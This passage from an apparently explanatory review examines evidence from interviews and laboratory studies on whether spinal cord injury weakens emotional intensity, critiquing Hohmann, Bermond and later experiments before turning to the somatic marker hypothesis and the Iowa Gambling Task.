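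The men's stories make the numbers easier to interpret. C. N., injured at C3–C4, was alone in bed when he dropped a lit cigarette where he could not reach it. He eventually put it out. He knew he could have burned to death, but he said he had not felt afraid at all. J. W., injured at T3–T4, was far from shore in a storm when a log holed his boat. He was afraid, but without the trapped panic he thought he would have felt before his injury.

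Men with lower back injuries said instead that their fear was probably as intense as ever but passed sooner. H. G., injured at L1, was still badly scared when a tyre burst at speed, but he calmed down as soon as he was safe. Before his injury, that would have taken two or three hours. Hohmann coded four of these five men as having less fear, although they had described shorter fear rather than weaker fear. Without them, the number of men whose fear had weakened falls from 18 to 14. Missing signals from the heart can't explain H. G.'s quick recovery, because his injury was well below the nerves to the heart.

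The three men who reported more fear all had sacral injuries and talked about falling. Two walked on crutches and one had an artificial leg, so they had good reason to worry. The two men with sacral injuries who walked with only a slight limp reported no change.

C. N. also said that he had once had a hot temper, but now he got "thinking mad, not shaking mad", and it was over in a minute. A. J., with an injury at C6–C7, called his a mental kind of anger. He still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but his anger had less heat than before. Hohmann thought this answered Sherrington and Cannon, whose animals had kept snarling after the operations, because the animals, like A. J., could have been acting angry without feeling it.

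### Sexual drive and sentimentality

Sexual excitement fell in 24 of the 25 men. Hohmann asked about feelings, but many of the men also talked about drive, meaning how much they wanted sex and how far they would go to get it. C. N. had once been "always on the prowl", with a hot, tense feeling all over his body. Since the injury he had kissed a few women and it had done nothing for him. A. J. still had sex and satisfied his partners, but he wanted it only with women he cared about, and his enjoyment came from pleasing them. In the lower back group, most of the men still had orgasms but found them less exciting than before.

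Four of the five men with sacral injuries had lost all sexual function, yet as a group they seemed to have more sexual drive and frustration than any other group. One of them, B. M., said that his heart pounded and he panted when he kissed a woman, and that he kept ending up in such situations although he knew he could not go through with it. Most of the men with neck and upper chest injuries could still have reflex erections but felt little urge for sex. So drive did not depend simply on the physical ability to have sex. This fits Hohmann's view that arousal elsewhere in the body, such as a pounding heart, gives desire much of its force.

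The loss of sexual excitement could have other explanations. People with sacral injuries keep the use of their hands and can usually walk to some extent, which makes it easier to meet people. E. H., who was injured at C2–C3, blamed his lack of interest in sex on his wife's lack of interest. Several men had married since their injury or had decided that casual sex no longer meant anything to them. Sexual excitement is also a poor guide to emotion in general. Genital numbness removes an obvious part of the experience, so a fall in sexual excitement would not surprise any theorist, including Cannon.

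All but two of the men Hohmann interviewed reported becoming more sentimental after their injury, and the two exceptions said that they had always cried easily. The increase had no clear relation to the height of the injury. Hohmann had not planned to study sentimentality, but he ended each interview by asking whether any other feelings had changed. Almost every man mentioned weeping or getting a lump in the throat when saying goodbye, in church or at a touching film, and Hohmann then asked about it systematically.

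The increase in tender feelings is hard to reconcile with any theory on which less bodily feedback simply means less emotion. James could have replied that a spinal injury spares the bodily reactions involved, since cranial nerves serve the tear glands and the throat. That would explain why tender feelings survive but not why they increase. Hohmann suggested that the men had a mild, lasting depression or had become more sensitive to feelings in coming to terms with their disability, but he had no data to decide between these explanations. He learned very little about grief, because 11 men could not compare their grief before and after the injury, and many thought of the injury itself as a greater grief than any before it.

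### Age, circumstances and the choice of memories

Hohmann had no comparison group of uninjured men, so his results could reflect the passage of time. His subjects were typically in their mid-thirties and were comparing themselves with how they had been in their twenties. R. P. said that he used to lose his temper and get into fights. Three of the men with upper chest injuries thought they had become more mature and better at controlling their anger. Greater maturity may well explain why anger had also faded in six of the ten men with lower back or sacral injuries, whose hearts and adrenal glands still responded to the brain.

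But ageing can't explain why fear faded most in the men with the highest injuries. In Hohmann's data, the men with neck injuries were the youngest group, with an average age of 30 and an average of six years since injury. The other groups averaged 35 to 40 years old and ten to twelve years since injury. If time were responsible, the men with neck injuries should have changed the least.

Circumstances are harder to rule out as an explanation, because a higher injury also means more paralysis and more dependence on other people. Someone who can't fight has a reason to stay calm, and one man in this sample said he had grown cautious because he could no longer defend himself. But a quieter life would not make C. N.'s burning cigarette less dangerous, and he found his lack of fear odd.

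Bermond and colleagues point to a flaw in Hohmann's instructions. He asked the men for a particularly notable experience from before the injury, but the later one only had to be comparable. A man might compare the worst fright of his youth with an ordinary near miss that resembled it. The earlier fear would seem stronger even if his capacity for fear had not changed. This bias could account for much of the average decrease, but it would affect men at every injury level, so it does little to explain the trend across levels.

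Hohmann's expectations could explain both. Before the study began, he and Ernest Bors, the physician in charge of the spinal service, believed that high injuries weaken emotion. Bors said he had never seen a patient with a complete neck injury show full-blown anger. Hohmann conducted the interviews himself, knowing each man's injury, and he does not mention anyone else checking the coding. With only 25 men, small cues such as a nod or a follow-up question might have been enough to produce a trend.

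### Bermond's 37 patients

Bermond and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. Their 37 patients had been injured an average of five years earlier, and none more than nine. The interviewers were trained assistants who had learned about both bodily and brain-based theories of emotion and had been told that the two were equally valid. They asked each patient for one experience of fear and one of anger from before the injury, and one of each from after it. The two experiences of each emotion had to match in what had happened and in how much was at stake for the patient.

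The patients went through a list of statements about each experience and marked those that applied, so they did not have to judge whether the later emotion was weaker. Some statements described bodily symptoms, such as shaky hands or rising blood pressure. Others, which Bermond and colleagues called mental responses, described impulses and appraisals, such as wanting someone's comfort or having no control over the situation. Each score was the number of statements marked.

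| Average score | Patients with a matched pair | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, mental | 23 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, bodily | 23 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, mental | 32 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, bodily | 32 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the rise in mental fear was statistically significant. Patients with higher injuries marked fewer bodily symptoms of fear after the injury (a correlation of 0.50), as expected from the anatomy, but the height of the injury had almost no relation to their mental scores (0.09). This directly challenges the amplifier claim, which predicts milder fears after higher injuries.

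The mental score probably doesn't measure intensity, though. A paralysed man in a burning house has less control than he used to and needs someone's help, so he may mark both statements because they are true, however strong or weak his fear is. The scoring could also have produced part of the rise. Bermond and colleagues counted "don't know" as "does not apply", and people presumably forget more about older events, which would lower the scores from before the injury. The same bias could have hidden a real fall in bodily symptoms.

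The unchanged bodily scores are surprising, given how many nerves these patients had lost. Some of them described emotional feelings in parts of the body where they should have felt nothing, and two rehabilitation doctors said that such phantom feelings were well known in their clinics. Bermond and colleagues also suggest that overactive spinal reflexes may cause stronger sensations in the parts of the body that can still feel. Hohmann's men mentioned neither phantom feelings nor stronger sensations. Bermond and colleagues take this as a sign that he had steered them towards talking about what they had lost.

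Finally, the patients rated how five emotions (fear, anger, joy, grief and sentimentality) had changed since the injury. They rated changes in each emotion's intensity, how quickly it began, how long it lasted and how often it occurred, which made 20 scales. The average showed more emotion on 18 of them. Bermond and colleagues give the two-tailed probability of a result at least that lopsided as 0.0002, but this is the one-tailed figure, the chance that 18 or more scales would show more emotion if each were a coin toss. The two-tailed figure, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, is 0.0004.

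The mistake matters less than the test's assumption that the 20 scales are independent, like coin tosses. The same 37 people filled in all of them, and someone who feels more emotional in general will probably mark several upwards. Neither probability is therefore reliable, and the individual scales are more useful.

Nine of the scales showed a significant increase, and seven of them concerned grief or sentimentality. The other two were the intensity of anger and the frequency of fear. Fear's intensity did not change significantly, with 12 patients reporting an increase, 5 a decrease and 19 no change. For anger's intensity, 14 reported an increase, 5 a decrease and 17 no change. That is only just significant, and one such result is likely by chance in 20 tests. Fear's duration was one of the two scales that leaned, though not significantly, towards a decrease, as in Hohmann's lower back group.

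Among the 14 Dutch patients with neck injuries, the only significant increases were in grief or sentimentality. Hohmann had also found increased sentimentality, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. They differ on fear and anger. All five of Hohmann's men with neck injuries said that both had weakened, while the 14 Dutch patients showed no significant change in either. A group of 14 is too small to exclude a moderate decrease, but a loss as large and general as the one Hohmann described should have been visible.

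### Would patients tell an able-bodied interviewer the truth?

Hohmann had already suggested that results like these could arise because patients hide changes in their feelings from interviewers. In 1959, for an unpublished dissertation, J. W. McKelligott asked patients with spinal cord injuries about such changes. They reported very few, and he suspected that they were holding back. Hohmann later interviewed some of the same men, who contradicted what they had told McKelligott. When he asked why, they said that he was "one of us" and would understand, whereas they had not wanted McKelligott to think them "some sort of oddball". Some admitted giving McKelligott false information.

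This objection is worth taking seriously because the interviewers in the Dutch study were also able-bodied strangers. A man who has lost the use of his legs may not want to tell a healthy visitor that he has also lost his sex drive and no longer gets angry. Hohmann's men seem to have been candid with him, even about weeping at films, which can't have been easy for a veteran to admit in the 1960s.

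Still, the two conflicting accounts don't show which answer was true, only that the men adapted their answers to the listener. Men who wanted to seem normal to McKelligott might have wanted to help Hohmann, whom they knew well and who had a theory. Bermond and colleagues reply that none of their interviewers sensed that being able-bodied was a problem, and that patients may have been more guarded in the late 1950s, when their prospects were worse. But an interviewer's impression is weak evidence, because the interviewer may not notice that a patient is hiding something.

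The Dutch results provide a better answer to Hohmann's reply. Patients who were trying to look normal would surely have hidden their tears, but these patients readily reported more grief and sentimentality. Hohmann's reply works only if they were open about crying but hid that they felt less afraid. That is possible, since numbness may seem stranger than tears, but it is unlikely.

After the study, Bermond and colleagues explained its purpose and mentioned that, in most theories, bodily feedback affects the intensity of emotion. About 20% of the patients then changed their minds about how emotional they were. This makes it more likely that Hohmann influenced his subjects without meaning to. It also weakens the Dutch self-ratings as evidence, because opinions that a short conversation can change were probably not very accurate.

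The wording of a question may affect how patients answer. *Interview Schedule 1* (2006), written for interviews with spinal patients, includes a question about whether their emotions have increased, with crying more at sad films as an example. The matching question about decreases has no example, so a patient who is unsure has more help remembering an increase than a decrease.

### Comparisons with other people

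*Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience* (Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher, 1988) relied less on memory. It compared people with spinal injuries to people disabled for other reasons and to people without disabilities. Those disabled for other reasons also lived with the frustrations and dependence of a disability, but their brains still received the signals that a spinal injury blocks. If disability alone dampens emotion, both disabled groups should feel emotions less strongly, whereas if lost feedback is responsible, only the spinal group should.

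The people with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and many said they felt some, particularly fear, more intensely than before. Chwalisz and her colleagues found some signs that bodily arousal strengthens emotions, but concluded that people can feel emotions without perceiving that arousal. This conclusion contradicts Lange and the strong form of James's theory, but is compatible with a modest version of the amplifier claim. Group comparisons can also mislead, because someone whose anger has been mild for ten years may come to call mild anger "very strong" and so score the same as everyone else.

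Deady, North and colleagues (2010), in *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness, expressivity*, also used an injured comparison group. They compared 24 patients with spinal injuries, in a study that targeted complete injuries at C6, with 20 people with orthopaedic injuries and 20 young adults. The spinal patients rated themselves as more emotionally expressive than they remembered being before, and did not differ from the orthopaedic patients in emotional awareness. People can express an emotion strongly without feeling it strongly, as A. J.'s cold shouting shows. Still, these results are difficult to reconcile with a general flattening of emotion after injuries at a level where Hohmann's theory predicts a large one.

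Bermond and colleagues describe the other two studies often cited in this dispute, from 1975 and 1985. Lowe and Carroll (1985) asked 29 patients, 16 of them with neck injuries, to imagine various situations and rate eight emotions as they might have felt them recently and before the injury. The ratings did not differ between the two periods, and the patients with neck injuries did not report weaker emotions than the rest. Imagined emotions may reflect what people believe about themselves more than what they feel, so this is fairly weak evidence for either side.

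Jasnos and Hakmiller (1975) are usually cited in support of Hohmann. They had 24 patients describe their strongest anger, irritation or fear since the injury, and then their reactions to pictures of attractive women and of injured women. Thirteen psychology students rated the descriptions for arousal and discomfort. Patients with neck injuries scored lower than the others only on their reactions to the attractive women. Bermond and colleagues object that the students were rating arousal, and people who no longer have sweaty palms and trembling legs will describe less of it. The patients with neck injuries also all lived in hospital, and had been injured an average of nine years earlier, compared with about three years for the others, most of whom lived at home. The lack of any difference for anger and fear seems to be stronger evidence against Hohmann than the difference for the pictures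 is for him.

### What counts as a weaker emotion

Hohmann's and Bermond's studies conflict partly because they treated "intensity" differently, so they could have recorded the same experience and reached opposite conclusions. W. E., one of Hohmann's men with a neck injury, said he called himself afraid before a hard exam but did not really feel afraid, because he was not tense or shaky and had no hollow feeling in his stomach. Hohmann counted this as less fear. On Bermond's questionnaire, the same man would have had a low bodily score and perhaps a normal mental one, and Bermond and colleagues would have concluded that his fear was intact.

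Bermond and colleagues think that this is largely what happened. They read "thinking mad, not shaking mad" as a description of fully developed anger without the bodily symptoms. That reading favors their view too much, because C. N. also said that his temper was nothing compared to what it had been, that his anger vanished within a minute, and that he had felt no fear when he might have burned to death. He seems to have been describing an emotion that was weaker as well as less physical. Yet he also worried a lot and built things up in his mind, so he clearly still appraised some situations as dangerous.

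Interviews also cannot rule out the possibility, raised by Reisenzein and Stephan, that these men are as angry as ever and merely lack a clue to their anger.

Hohmann's account nonetheless became the standard one. Bermond and colleagues complained in 1991 that textbooks cited him and ignored the studies that disagreed, and Deady and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2010. Macmillan's textbook figure *Losing Emotion* presents as fact that spinal injury blunts emotion and that high injuries blunt it most. Pecchinenda and colleagues still wrote in 2022 that several studies suggest a marked reduction. The before-and-after reports do not support so general a claim. They give good evidence that patients become more tearful, and reasonable evidence that high injuries remove much of the bodily feeling from fear and anger. The evidence that fear and anger themselves become weaker comes mainly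 from 25 interviews by Hohmann, who expected that result.

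## What do laboratory tests of emotion show after spinal cord injury?

Interviews about emotion before and after an injury depend on old memories. In laboratory tests, researchers avoid that problem by showing injured and uninjured people the same pictures, or giving them the same shocks, and recording their immediate responses. In most of these tests, patients with spinal cord injuries have rated their feelings about as strongly as other people do, even when their sweat glands did not react. But the samples are small and mixed, and in several of the best-known studies, researchers did not ask patients how strongly they felt.

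Many of the researchers used photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard set that includes babies, food, weapons and mutilated bodies. Viewers usually rate how pleasant or unpleasant each picture is (valence) and how calm or stirred up it makes them feel (arousal). Arousal is closer to emotional intensity, so if bodily feedback amplifies emotion, people with high injuries should give lower arousal ratings than everyone else.

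### Ratings of pleasant and unpleasant pictures

In *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion* (2002), Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues showed the pictures to 19 patients and 19 uninjured people of similar age, sex and education. The groups did not differ in their ratings of valence or arousal. Hearts slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones in both groups. In a 2004 paper, the same group again found little or no loss of subjective emotion.

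The two groups did differ in skin conductance, which rises as the skin sweats. It varied with the type of picture in the uninjured group but not in the patients, according to *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on thinking and emotion in these patients. So at least some of the patients had lost part of their sympathetic output. Their normal heart response is less informative, because the vagus nerve slows the heart and a spinal injury spares that nerve.

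The equal ratings are evidence against James's theory only to the extent that these patients had lost the bodily signals it depends on, and many probably had not. Only four of the 19 had neck injuries, and the injuries in the group ranged from complete to incomplete (grade D).

In 2005 Mack, Birbaumer and colleagues compared patients with high neck injuries, ordinary uninjured people, and endurance athletes, whose sympathetic systems are unusually quiet at rest. The athletes were a useful comparison because they resembled the patients in this respect without being paralysed or grieving. Skin responses to the pictures were absent in the patients and reduced in the athletes. Both groups also tended to find pleasant pictures less pleasant, and unpleasant ones less unpleasant, than the other participants did. Mack and colleagues took this resemblance as a sign that feedback from the sympathetic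 system contributes to emotion.

The argument rests on a tendency in an exploratory study. The athletes tended to give milder valence ratings, but arousal ratings did not differ, and the brain's electrical responses to the pictures were similar in all three groups. The argument is attractive because disability can't easily explain the athletes' milder ratings, but temperament might, since people who choose endurance sports may be calmer than people who don't.

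### How large a loss could 19 patients hide?

A comparison of 19 patients with 19 uninjured people can rule out only large differences. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that uninjured people rate their arousal at unpleasant pictures at 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 2 points. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 2 × √(2/19), or about 0.65 points. For the study to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference must be about 2.9 times that size, or 1.9 points. The patients' average would have to be about 4.1, nearly a third lower than that of uninjured people. If it were 5, the study would miss the difference about two times in three.

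The mix of injuries makes a loss of emotion even harder to detect. Suppose that only neck injuries weaken emotion, and that they halve ratings from 6 to 3. With four such patients among the 19, the group average would drop by only 0.6 points, and the study would have about a one in seven chance of detecting this. Comparing those four directly with the other 15 would have about a 70% chance of detecting a loss that large. Moro and colleagues report that the height of the injury made no difference in this study, so a halving is fairly unlikely. But even the direct comparison would miss a loss of one third more than half the time. If ratings vary less between people than assumed here, the study could have detected proportionally smaller losses.

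A later experiment, *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019), had a more suitable sample of 20 patients, 18 of them with neck injuries, and 20 matched controls. They saw pictures of people in pleasant, neutral and unpleasant situations. They judged whether each scene was positive, neutral or negative, and rated how strong an emotion they felt about the person and how calm or aroused the picture made them feel. The patients' ratings of emotion and arousal did not differ significantly from the controls' for any type of picture.

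Guadagni and colleagues had predicted blunted responses, and the examiner who entered the patients' answers did not know the prediction, so expectations can't explain this result, though they may have shaped Hohmann's. The study is probably the best laboratory evidence that high injuries leave feelings largely intact. However, only seven of the patients had complete injuries, the scale had four points, and a study of this size could miss a one-quarter loss of feeling. The result does make the near-total loss of emotion that Lange's theory predicts very unlikely.

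Guadagni and colleagues also found that patients who had lived with their injuries for longer reported weaker feelings about the pleasant pictures (a correlation of −0.67). Damasio's as-if body loop might explain this, if the brain gets worse at simulating bodily reactions without fresh signals. But the unpleasant pictures showed no such trend, although bodily reactions should matter at least as much there. The patients had been injured between one month and 42 years earlier, and people injured decades apart have had very different lives and medical care, which might also explain the correlation.

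### Naming a feeling and remembering a story

In *Contribution of interoceptive information to emotional processing*, Pistoia, Carolei and Sacco (2015) compared 10 patients who had complete spinal cord injuries at the neck with 20 controls. Both groups recognised emotions in photographs of faces equally well. Participants also looked at emotional scenes and chose the emotion they felt from a fixed set of labels. The patients had more trouble than the controls with scenes meant to arouse fear or anger, but not with scenes meant to arouse other emotions. Pistoia and colleagues concluded that people need to sense their own internal state to experience such basic emotions at first hand.

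Yet the patients rated the intensity of their responses about as highly as the controls did, according to Guadagni and colleagues, whose team included all three of these researchers. Schachter and Singer's theory predicts the reverse, that patients would feel the same kinds of emotion but less strongly. A simpler explanation is that all 10 patients had been injured within the previous year. Someone who has recently broken his neck may well feel sad at a violent scene, and the researchers would presumably have scored that as a mistake.

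Other patients with neck injuries don't seem to find their feelings hard to identify. In *Alexithymia and sense of coherence in patients with total spinal cord transection*, O'Carroll, Ayling and colleagues (2003) gave 20 people with complete injuries at C6 and 20 controls a questionnaire on alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. The patients reported a lower quality of life, but their alexithymia scores were no higher than the controls' scores. This result makes a widespread problem unlikely, though a questionnaire about feelings in general may miss a problem that shows up only with particular scenes.

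Researchers can use memory to test for emotion without asking people what they feel. People usually remember upsetting events better than dull ones, and drug experiments suggest that adrenaline contributes to this. Deady and colleagues studied 24 patients with complete injuries at C6, whose brains could no longer trigger a release of adrenaline. If emotional events are easier to remember only because of that release, the patients should have lost the advantage. They watched an emotional story told with slides and took memory tests half an hour later. Moro and colleagues report that the patients remembered verbal material less well than the controls did, but remembered the emotional material just as well. The story was evidently memorable without the release of adrenaline, though a story told in a laboratory is much milder than a real emergency.

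### Counting heartbeats

The strongest laboratory evidence that feedback amplifies emotion comes from a 1994 study by Montoya and Schandry of 13 patients with complete injuries, six of them in the neck. Moro and colleagues report that the patients were worse than uninjured people at perceiving their own heartbeats and described their emotions as weaker. Lucci, Sablone and Nista report in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (2016) that people who perceived their heartbeats more accurately reported stronger emotions. Chwalisz and her colleagues had found a similar link for fear and sadness in 1988.

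Montoya and Schandry's study has an advantage over the others because it measured both emotional feeling and how well people could sense their heartbeat, one of the signals that might produce the feeling. But if they calculated the correlation across both groups together, it could arise because the patients scored lower on both measures. Depression or pain might have lowered the patients' emotion ratings for reasons unrelated to the heart. People can also do well on some heartbeat tasks by guessing from what they know about normal heart rates.

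### Learning to fear a face

Nicotra and colleagues showed four angry faces, two male and two female, to seven patients and seven uninjured people as each lay in a brain scanner. The faces appeared in random order for half a second each, and the person pressed a button to indicate the sex of each face. One face came with a painful electric shock to the arm on half of its appearances. Another face of the same sex never did, so it served as a safe comparison. After enough repetitions, people normally respond to the first face as a threat even when no shock follows, an effect called fear conditioning.

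The researchers compared the times the threatening face appeared without a shock with the times the safe face appeared. Any difference should then reflect the expectation of pain rather than the pain itself.

A third face was paired with a shock to the leg, which the patients couldn't feel. The first four patients showed no brain or heart response to the shock, so the vagus nerve did not seem to carry signals from a brief skin shock to the brain, bypassing the injury. For the last three patients, the researchers replaced the leg shock with a loud burst of noise to make the patients' session roughly as unpleasant as the controls'.

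All seven patients found the arm shock painful and could say which face predicted it. In the uninjured group, that face slowed the heart and narrowed the blood vessels in the fingers. In the patients, the shock itself slowed the heart more than it did in the uninjured group, but the face clearly slowed it in only one of the seven. None of the patients showed significant narrowing of the vessels in response to the face.

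Lost sympathetic control could explain the missing response in the vessels, but not the missing response in the heart, because the vagus nerve was intact and had just slowed the heart when the shock came. Nicotra and colleagues inferred that the patients' brains had learned the threat less well at an automatic level, although the patients were consciously aware of it. If so, the injury would have changed how the brain itself handles fear, as well as interrupting its signals to the body.

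On the scans, the threat activated the front of the insula and nearby regions in both groups. The patients had less activity than the controls in the subgenual cingulate, a region at the base of the frontal lobes that researchers have linked to depression. They had more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate and the periaqueductal grey, which both respond to pain. Nicotra and colleagues suggest that the patients' pain system had become oversensitive, and that the changes in the subgenual cingulate might make some patients vulnerable to depression.

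Seven patients are enough to show that such differences are worth investigating, but not much more. Four had neck injuries and three had chest injuries. Their injury grades ranged from A to D, and they had been injured for between 14 weeks and six years. One had an inflammation of the spinal cord and full muscle strength. With patients this varied, the group average may not describe any of them. If lost feedback caused the differences, they should be larger in patients who had lost more of it. Nicotra and colleagues saw no simple relation with the level or grade of the injury, but seven patients are too few to show one reliably.

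Small studies are also likely to exaggerate the differences they detect, because only large measured differences reach statistical significance. Even for a single measurement, a comparison of seven people with seven has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. A whole-brain analysis has to meet a stricter threshold because it tests thousands of locations. Nicotra and colleagues also did not measure how afraid anyone felt, so less activity in the subgenual cingulate does not establish that people felt less fear.

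Patients' brains can also respond differently when a task has nothing to do with emotion. For *Altered insula modulation during salience processing in chronic spinal cord injury* (2026), Sritharan, Diana and colleagues scanned 26 patients and 26 controls while they reported the direction of an arrow and ignored the shapes around it. The patients were correct 96% of the time and the controls 98%. In the 22 patients with usable scans, the left insula was more active when squares surrounded the arrow than when the surrounding shapes were arrows pointing the wrong way. The controls showed the opposite pattern.

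Sritharan and colleagues were studying attention, so their result may not be related to emotion. The insula receives many signals from the organs, but it also takes part in attention. The result makes the older scan harder to interpret, because unusual activity during a threat may reflect a general change in how patients' brains respond to what they see.

### Other people's pain and one's own body

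Studies of empathy give contradictory results, and pain may be the reason. Guadagni and colleagues found that patients scored higher than controls on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives (24.6 against 21.2). They suggested that patients make up for missing bodily signals by reasoning about what others feel. But the patients' emotional responses were normal, so it is unclear what they would need to make up for.

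Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, used the same questionnaire with 15 patients and 15 controls and found the reverse. Patients scored 16.4 for perspective taking, against 20.6 for controls, and reported less concern for others. The patients took longer to classify pictures of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds against 790), but were no slower with pictures of a cotton bud.

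All 15 patients had spinal injuries at chest level, so they had lost less feedback than most patients in the 2019 study, yet they seemed less empathic. If losing feedback reduced empathy, they should have seemed more empathic. But they all also had chronic pain, and those who found it more unpleasant tended to report less concern for others (correlation −0.62). Pain seems the likelier cause, although Galli and colleagues had no group of patients without pain to confirm it.

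After spinal cord injury, people's bodily reactions to others' pain may weaken even when their judgements of it don't. In *Spinal cord injury and emotional responses*, Caffini, Scandola and Moro showed 14 people with complete paraplegia and 14 controls virtual-reality videos of a syringe pricking a hand or a foot. The groups' skin responses differed when the needle went into the foot. In a similar experiment that Moro and colleagues describe, patients judged the pain much as the controls did, but they sweated less and the muscle that draws the eyebrows together responded less. A facial nerve controls that muscle, so the spinal injury can't have blocked the signal to frown. Either the patients' brains reacted less to the needle, or years of injections and hospital visits had made needles less shocking to them.

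Some patients also feel detached from their own bodies. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues gave 30 patients and 16 controls a questionnaire on depersonalisation, the sense that one's body or experiences are unreal or not one's own. The patients averaged 41.1 and the controls 22.8, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Psychiatrists usually suspect a disorder at a score of about 70.

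The groups differed clearly on only three of the 28 items. The patients more often felt that parts of their body did not belong to them, that they had to touch themselves to be sure they had a body, and that eating had become automatic because they had lost sensations such as hunger. For someone who can't feel their legs or stomach, these answers may be a fairly literal description of the injury. The questionnaire also asks about emotional numbness, such as laughing or crying without feeling anything, but the groups didn't differ clearly on those items.

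### Depression, pain, drugs and brain injury

Several common consequences of a spinal injury could make patients look emotionally different even if the loss of bodily feedback had no effect. Moro and colleagues estimate that depression affects around a quarter of people with spinal injuries. Lucci and colleagues say that about a third have both a mood disorder and neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves. Drugs for pain and muscle spasms can cause drowsiness, but Moro and colleagues found no research on how the drugs for spasms affect thinking in these patients. Low blood pressure and disturbed breathing during sleep are also common after high injuries, and both are associated with poorer attention and memory.

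A crash or fall that breaks someone's neck can also injure the brain, and a brain injury can affect emotion on its own. Moro and colleagues list one sample of 31 patients in which 74% also had a brain injury. *Identifying and regulating emotions after acquired brain injury* compares 43 people who had brain injuries with 42 controls, and reports more depression and a tendency towards lower emotional awareness in the injured group.

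Other complications could hide a real loss. An incomplete injury may leave enough feedback for normal emotion. Patients may also mistake the anxiety and headache of autonomic dysreflexia for an emotional response. The table shows how the main emotion studies dealt with two of these problems, and whether they measured intensity.

| Study | Patients | Injuries | Brain injury | Felt intensity compared with uninjured people |
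|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montoya and Schandry | 13 | Complete; 6 in the neck | Not reported | Lower |
| Prieto Sánchez and colleagues | 19 | Grades A to D; 4 in the neck | Not reported | No significant difference |
| O'Carroll and colleagues | 20 | Complete, at C6 | Excluded | Not measured |
| Nicotra and colleagues | 7 | Grades A to D; 4 in the neck | Checked by scan | Not measured |
| Deady and colleagues | 24 | Complete, at C6 | Excluded | Not measured |
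| Pistoia and colleagues | 10 | Complete, in the neck | Excluded | No significant difference |
| Guadagni and colleagues | 20 | Grades A to C; 18 in the neck | Not reported | No significant difference |

These objections weaken the findings about feeling, but not the missing sweat responses, which follow directly from the anatomy. Lucci and colleagues criticise the 2015 experiment on fearful and angry scenes for not recording bodily responses, and for leaving mood, pain and dysreflexia as possible explanations. Nicotra and colleagues checked for mood disorders and neuropathic pain and found neither, so their scans are less open to this criticism, but the scans do not measure how intense the emotions were. The remaining evidence is the weaker emotions of Montoya and Schandry's 13 patients, for which pain and brain injury are both hard to rule out.

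Questionnaires about emotional skills have a further problem, because the answers can reflect the practical effects of disability rather than the loss of bodily feedback. *Emotional Intelligence in Patients with Spinal Cord Injury (SCI)* (Saberi and Ghajarzadeh, 2017) surveyed 110 patients and 80 healthy people, a far larger sample than in any of the experiments. According to Moro and colleagues, the patients scored lower on traits such as self-regard, assertiveness, independence and stress tolerance, especially if their injuries were high, but not on empathy or relationships. Someone who needs help to get dressed has good reason to rate his independence lower, however much of his body he can feel. Moro and colleagues conclude from the literature as a whole that emotional regulation suffers after spinal injury and that the body plays a crucial part in mental life, but the experiments don't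 support so strong a conclusion about emotional intensity.

Lucci and colleagues recommend comparing spinal patients with people who have had other serious losses, such as the removal of a breast or the prostate. People with low spinal injuries would be a closer match for those with neck injuries. They have often had the same kind of accident, use a wheelchair, live with pain and take similar drugs, but the brain still controls most of their sympathetic system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 people with low injuries and 64 with neck injuries that are complete for the autonomic nerves. That total of 128 is more than five times the number of patients in any experiment in the table.

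## Do drive and decision-making depend on feedback from the body?

Ratings of pictures measure how people feel, but not what they would choose or how hard they would work to get it. Feeling and motivation can change separately. The anger of Hohmann's patient A. J. had lost its heat, but he still confronted people who behaved unjustly, whereas C. N. had largely lost his sexual drive. Researchers can study motivation, even in animals, by counting choices, button presses and meals instead of asking anyone to describe a feeling. The results suggest that people can make good decisions with much less bodily feedback than normal, but that willingness to work for a reward may depend partly on signals from the gut.

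### Somatic markers

Damasio extended his bodily theory of emotion to decisions with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that bodily reactions, shaped by past experience, steer people away from bad options and towards good ones.

Damasio wanted to explain the effects of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes a man known as EVR, who lost this area on both sides because of a brain tumour. He did at least as well as other people on tests of reasoning, memory and social knowledge. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients like him also had trouble expressing and feeling emotion, and Damasio suspected that this was why they made bad decisions.

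Suppose a charming business partner once cheated a man out of his savings. Years later, the man's stomach tightens when a similar person offers him a deal. On Damasio's theory, this reaction is a somatic marker that acts as a warning, so he can reject the offer without thinking through every consequence. A pleasant reaction would have encouraged him to accept. He may not notice the marker, which may be a real change in his body or an imitation of one in his brain, through the as-if body loop. Without markers, he would have to compare all his options by logic, which is slow and often impossible when the outcomes are uncertain.

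The somatic marker hypothesis has never been very precise. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates a general version, that people need bodily states to make any decision, from a more specific one with different predictions. People with high spinal cord injuries do make decisions, so researchers have asked whether they make worse ones.

### Four decks of cards

The usual test is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa developed in the 1990s. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs or when the game will end.

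| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result over ten cards |
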